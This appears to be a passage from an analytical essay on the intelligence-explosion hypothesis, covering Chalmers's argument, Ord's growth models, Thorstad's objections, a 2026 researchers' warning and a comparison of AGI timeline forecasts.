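Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's reasoning into an argument with separate premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

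1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Every line also includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a shortage of energy or a decision not to build them. Chalmers thought such a decision was the most likely obstacle, so his conclusion could still be true if people prevented superintelligence.

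Chalmers gives two main reasons to expect AI. First, the brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to do the same much faster. He judges intelligence by behaviour alone, so he can leave aside whether such a machine would be conscious.

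Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the argument from evolution. Anyone who asks how hard it is for intelligence to evolve lives on a planet where it did, even if that took extraordinary luck, so our existence doesn't show that it is easy. Carter's hard-steps argument relies on the same effect. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his answer to 26 commentaries, Chalmers still took the evolutionary argument seriously but gave it a secondary role.

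Machine learning has since given the first premise more support than either argument. In 2010, Chalmers listed machine learning as a possible route to human-level AI, but wrote that he would be surprised to see such AI within three decades.

The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the AI. Some methods of producing intelligence are hard to improve. Biological reproduction makes human-level minds, but improving the process doesn't make cleverer babies, and simulating a brain more accurately eventually gives only a closer copy of the same person. Programs and learning algorithms can nearly always be improved. Someone who denies this step must hold that human intelligence happens to lie at or near a limit, either on intelligence itself or on what people can design.

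Such a coincidence seems unlikely, and chess and Go programs didn't stop at the level of the best human players. But those programs could practise against themselves, and progress may be slower in the fields Patel had in mind, where a computer can't check the answers.

### Do the gains stay proportional?

Chalmers gets from AI+ to AI++ by imagining a sequence of machines, each designing the next. If a machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer, and this makes it 10% better at designing intelligent machines, it can build a successor that is 10% more intelligent again. The argument assumes that gains in intelligence bring proportional gains in design ability, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis.

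If each new machine is 10% more intelligent than the one before, the forty-ninth is more than 100 times as intelligent as the starting point. If each gain is instead half the previous one (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on), no machine is ever more than about 21% more intelligent than the starting point. Both sequences begin with the same 10% gain, so we can't tell from the first machine which one we are in.

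Chalmers defends proportionality with one example. He suggests that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was small, but led to the difference between a computer and "nothing of importance". Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is a single observation from the start of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. Thorstad also argues that Chalmers confuses intelligence with the ability to design intelligent systems, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing without being able to design a computer.

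Both objections are right. The example shows that a gain can be more than proportional once, but the argument works only if gains stay roughly proportional over many generations. Chalmers had already called proportionality the key issue and regretted that none of his commentators had focused on it.

He also reports a good parody from a teacher in one of his audiences. Suppose we train a superteacher, who surpasses every existing teacher at teaching. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so the superteacher could train an even better teacher, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone would believe this, probably because students' brains limit what even a perfect teacher can achieve. Machines differ because their brains can change from one generation to the next, but the parody shows that the form of Good's argument doesn't guarantee an explosion.

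The argument doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity. Chalmers shows that it works for any ability, provided that an increase in the ability brings a proportionate increase in the power to create systems that have it. Programming might be such an ability, but runaway growth in it would produce a singularity only if other abilities, such as doing science or running a company, rose too. Chalmers suspects that enough of them would, but leaves open how closely the abilities are connected.

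### The condition for an explosion

Economists have a more precise version of the proportionality question. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let $A$ be the level of technology and $L$ the number of researchers. Then

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta\,L^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$$

where $\delta$ is a constant for the productivity of researchers. The exponent $\lambda$ is at most 1, because twice as many people working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work and so achieve less than twice as much. The exponent $\beta$ is positive, because ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

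Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on AI, and let $A$ be the efficiency with which they use computing power. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so $L = CA$, where $C$ is the amount of computing power. Substituting this and dividing by $A$ gives the growth rate:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta\,C^{\lambda}A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

If $C$ stays fixed, progress speeds up only if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$. Higher efficiency provides more researchers, whose contribution depends on $\lambda$, but achieving it uses up the easier ideas, which $\beta$ measures. This is the same equation that gave the population curve its final date, with $b = \lambda-\beta$.

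Each doubling of $A$ takes $2^{-(\lambda-\beta)}$ times as long as the previous one. If the first doubling takes a year, the results are:

| $\lambda-\beta$ | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | What happens later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.87 | 5.8 years | $A$ becomes infinite after 7.7 years |
| 0 | 1 | 10 years | Exponential growth continues |
| −0.2 | 1.15 | 20 years | Growth continues, but ever more slowly |

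At 0.2, the doubling times add up to a finite total, much as Alexander's did. AI can keep improving even when the value is negative. At −0.2 there is no explosion, but efficiency still doubles ten times in two decades, an increase of about a thousandfold.

This model describes an explosion in the amount of research labour, not in intelligence. The explosion could produce enormous numbers of AI researchers, none of them more intelligent than the first. Ord regards this as something of a lower bound, because the systems could also work on becoming more intelligent. The result is still weaker than Chalmers's conclusion, which requires a mind as far beyond ours as ours is beyond a mouse's.

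### How long is a generation?

The equation assumes that each improvement immediately helps to produce the next. In reality, people or AI systems must first design a new model, train it and put it to work. In a paper published in August 2026, Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time and shows that it matters more than the size of the improvements.

For growth to become infinite by a fixed date, infinitely many generations have to fit into a finite time. Let $T_n$ be the length of generation $n$ and $\Delta A_n$ the improvement it brings. Ord proves that there is a finite-time singularity exactly when

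$$\sum T_n < \infty \quad\text{and}\quad \sum \Delta A_n = \infty$$

The improvements can even get smaller, provided their sum has no limit. Generations that take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on don't shorten fast enough, because their total length grows without limit, though very slowly (it is only about 14 years after a million generations). Halving the length each time is fast enough. In 1985 the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described such a case, in which AI systems design chips. Each doubling of chip speed makes the systems work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long, as in Alexander's population example. If the first doubling takes two years, infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

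Training a model or building a chip factory takes time. Suppose that each generation in the 0.2 row of the table doubles efficiency but takes at least a month. Growth follows the original curve for about seven years, by which time $A$ has risen roughly 260,000-fold. After that, $A$ doubles once a month. It no longer becomes infinite at a finite date, but it still grows about 4,000-fold a year.

Growth can therefore be faster than exponential without a finite-time singularity. Ord shows that even the continuous equations allow this. For example, if $dA/dt = A\log A$, the number of digits in $A$ grows exponentially but never becomes infinite. In a 2003 discussion, Kurzweil preferred an equation of this form because he couldn't see how a finite world could hold infinite knowledge.

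Ord thinks a more realistic explosion would pass through several phases. At first, AI improves exponentially at the speed of human research. As machines take over the research, AI generations get shorter and the growth rate climbs. Once generations can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate, and finally levels off near some ceiling. The ceiling could be the limits of intelligence itself, or it could be much lower, for instance if the best possible neural network falls far short of what other designs could do.

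This makes a true explosion hard to recognise from data. Suppose some measure of AI grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after, and so on. It would increase about 310-fold in a year yet never reach infinity. Whether a measure reaches infinity by some date depends on its entire future curve, which a few months of measurements can't reveal. METR's estimate that the pace of Anthropic's progress has nearly doubled therefore can't settle the question.

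Some measures can also reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. A system that fails one task in 100 completes 100 tasks per failure on average, and one that fails one in 1,000 completes 1,000. If it never fails, the number is infinite, but the system has only become perfectly reliable at one kind of task. Ord warns that the same could happen with METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks that AI can complete.

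Rapid AI research could still be dangerous even if it doesn't keep accelerating. Ord points out that a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad argues against the claim that self-improving machines will increase in intelligence at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks a claim this extraordinary needs strong evidence, which he doesn't find in the arguments of Chalmers or Bostrom. He also gives four reasons to doubt that such growth would last.

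**Ideas get harder to find.** In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than 40 approved drugs. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to keep Moore's law going rose 18-fold. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with machines wouldn't change this, because the difficulty lies in the problem itself.

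This is a strong case that $\beta$ is above zero, but an explosion fails only if $\beta$ is at least as large as $\lambda$. The figures for Moore's law actually suggest the opposite. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, it rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, while research effort rose only 18-fold. In Jones's equation, a constant growth rate over that time requires

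$$18^{\lambda} = (3\times10^{6})^{\beta}$$

which makes $\beta$ about a fifth of $\lambda$. If chips could have supplied their own researchers, their number would have risen far more than the work required.

However, this calculation treats researchers as the only input. Chipmaking also needs factories, machines and money, which don't double whenever chips do. The calculation also covers chips, not AI software, and $\beta$ may have been rising as transistors approached the size of atoms.

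If nine tenths of a process can become infinitely fast and the other tenth can't speed up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast. Thorstad infers that one bottleneck, such as building a chip factory, could hold back the entire loop. Ord's minimum generation time is another bottleneck. Both are good reasons to doubt an infinite value but weaker reasons to doubt a singularity, since AI research at ten times its present pace might be enough to break with earlier human experience.

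**Physical limits.** The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing more of them together makes chips hard to cool. Every path to better AI will meet such limits eventually. Chalmers accepts that physics sets limits but thinks human brains are unlikely to be close to them. As with Szabo's argument from physics, the dispute is about how high the limits are. Nobody knows, and the limits of today's chips and methods may be much lower than those set by physics.

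**Hardware improves faster than performance.** Transistor counts rose 33-million-fold from 1972 to 2022, but few would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent. Thorstad cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration, in which exponential increases in computing power brought at best linear gains in performance. If intelligence behaves the same way, computing power would have to grow much faster than exponentially for intelligence to grow even exponentially.

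Part of this contrast comes from the choice of scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a player who gains 400 points has ten times the odds of beating a given opponent. Ord notes that chess programs' steady improvement is linear in rating but exponential in the odds of winning, and neither scale is obviously the right one. Chalmers similarly conceded that any measure of intelligence on which his argument works can be rescaled into one on which it fails. The practical question is how much more research a better system can do, and choosing a scale doesn't answer it.

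Thorstad's objections succeed against confident predictions of endless acceleration, but they don't rule out AI research speeding up greatly for a few years. Chalmers had made a related point against an earlier critic. He argued that even if machines never became much more intelligent than people, a machine that did in a second what hundreds of geniuses did in the five years of the Manhattan Project would be far beyond us.

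### The warning of September 2026

Twenty-two researchers published the paper *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* on 28 September 2026. They included OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who pioneered the neural networks behind modern AI. The company scientists signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

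According to HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*, the 22 researchers define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration, driven by AI, that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. This is a much weaker claim than the one Thorstad attacks, because it doesn't require machines to reach any particular level or the acceleration to continue. He and the researchers could therefore both be right.

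Their central estimate is of $r$, the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if $r$ is above 1. 董 reports in *AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文* that they cite historical data from three areas of AI research, with central estimates of $r$ from about 1.2 to 1.9. They calculate that progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half if AI did all the research and returns stayed at that level.

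This is better evidence than a single remark about Turing, because it comes from measured progress in the relevant field. But human researchers made that progress, and they had rapidly growing amounts of computing power for their experiments. If the estimates don't fully account for that growth, they overstate how much the researchers contributed. The calculation also assumes complete automation. According to InfoCom, the researchers who made the calculation say that limited hardware, the difficulty of automating everything or diminishing returns could slow or prevent an explosion.

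They also estimate that a leading company's existing chips could run the equivalent of at least several million top researchers, compared with the few thousand people on its research staff. In Jones's equation, a workforce a thousand times larger speeds up progress by a factor of only $1000^{\lambda}$, which is about 32 if $\lambda$ is one half and 10 if it is one third. Running so many researchers would also leave less computing power for their experiments.

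정 (2026), in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협*, reports scholars' view that within two years AI could do most research projects that now take people months. That would be a large step towards full automation, but it is not a forecast of when the intelligence explosion itself would happen.

### What the forecasts are forecasts of

In 1965 Good thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine before 2000. Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Chalmers lists a 1996 forecast by Yudkowsky of a singularity by 2021, which was based on hardware trends and which Yudkowsky later abandoned. Good's and Yudkowsky's dates have passed without the events they predicted, and Vinge's range has about four years left.

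In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil estimated that a computer needs about $10^{16}$ calculations per second to match what a human brain does, and expected \$1,000 to buy that much computing power by around 2020. He allowed most of the 2020s for scientists to work out how the brain operates, and so expected a machine to pass the Turing test by 2029.

His date for the singularity, 2045, comes from a further extrapolation. By then he expected \$1,000 to buy $10^{26}$ calculations per second. If the world spends a trillion dollars a year on computing, it buys a billion times that amount, or $10^{35}$. Ten billion human brains perform $10^{26}$ between them. The machines bought in one year would therefore have

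$$\frac{10^{35}}{10^{26}} = 10^{9}$$

times the capacity of all living people, and Kurzweil considered that enough for a profound transformation of human life.

But Kurzweil chose the factor of a billion, and nothing in his calculation requires it. On his figures, computing power per dollar doubles about every nine months, so a factor of a million would give a date around 2037. A factor of one, meaning that machines bought in a single year match all of humanity, would give a date around 2022.

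Hardware is also behind Kurzweil's schedule. A leading graphics card that cost about \$1,600 in 2022 does nearly $10^{14}$ calculations per second at standard precision, so \$1,000 bought roughly a two-hundredth of the computing power he had expected by 2020. AI advanced quickly anyway, because companies spent far more on computing and researchers found better methods. This supports Chalmers's view that software was the main obstacle and that hardware trends are a poor guide to dates.

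Recent forecasts rely less on comparisons with the brain. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI matches the best human programmers in March 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. The group considered this scenario plausible, but it was not their median forecast. A model the group released in December 2025 put the full automation of programming about three years later than its earlier model had. In April 2026, its "Q1 2026 Timelines Update" estimated that the length of task AI can complete was doubling every four to four and a half months, and faster doubling brings such dates forward.

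Metaculus, a website that pools predictions, runs two questions about general AI. In July 2026 its forecasters expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. A system meets the weaker definition if it passes a set of tests that includes school mathematics and an old video game. The stronger definition also requires it to assemble a model car, so the later date depends partly on robotics.

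The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction. Its June 2026 report, "Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines", defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If it does arrive by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Because the 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, the experts' figures imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%). The institute says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

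| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine | Probably before 2000 |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Machine passes the Turing test | 2029 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Singularity | 2045 |
| Chalmers, 2010 | Human-level AI | Probably before 2100 |
| AI Futures Project, 2025 | Superintelligence, in a scenario | End of 2027 |
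| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026, experts | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026, superforecasters | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |

Much of the difference between 2028 and 2050 comes from the definitions. A system could pass the weaker Metaculus tests and still do legal work worse than most lawyers. To date the singularity, forecasters also have to add the time between human-level AI and whatever they mean by a singularity. Kurzweil allowed 16 years between the two, while *AI 2027* has about nine months between superhuman programmers and superintelligence. Starting from Metaculus's October 2032, a 16-year gap gives 2048 and a nine-month gap gives mid-2033.

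An intelligence explosion could even begin before the event that most of these forecasters are trying to date. It requires machines that are good at AI research, and these might appear before any machine can assemble a model car or outperform most professionals in every office job.
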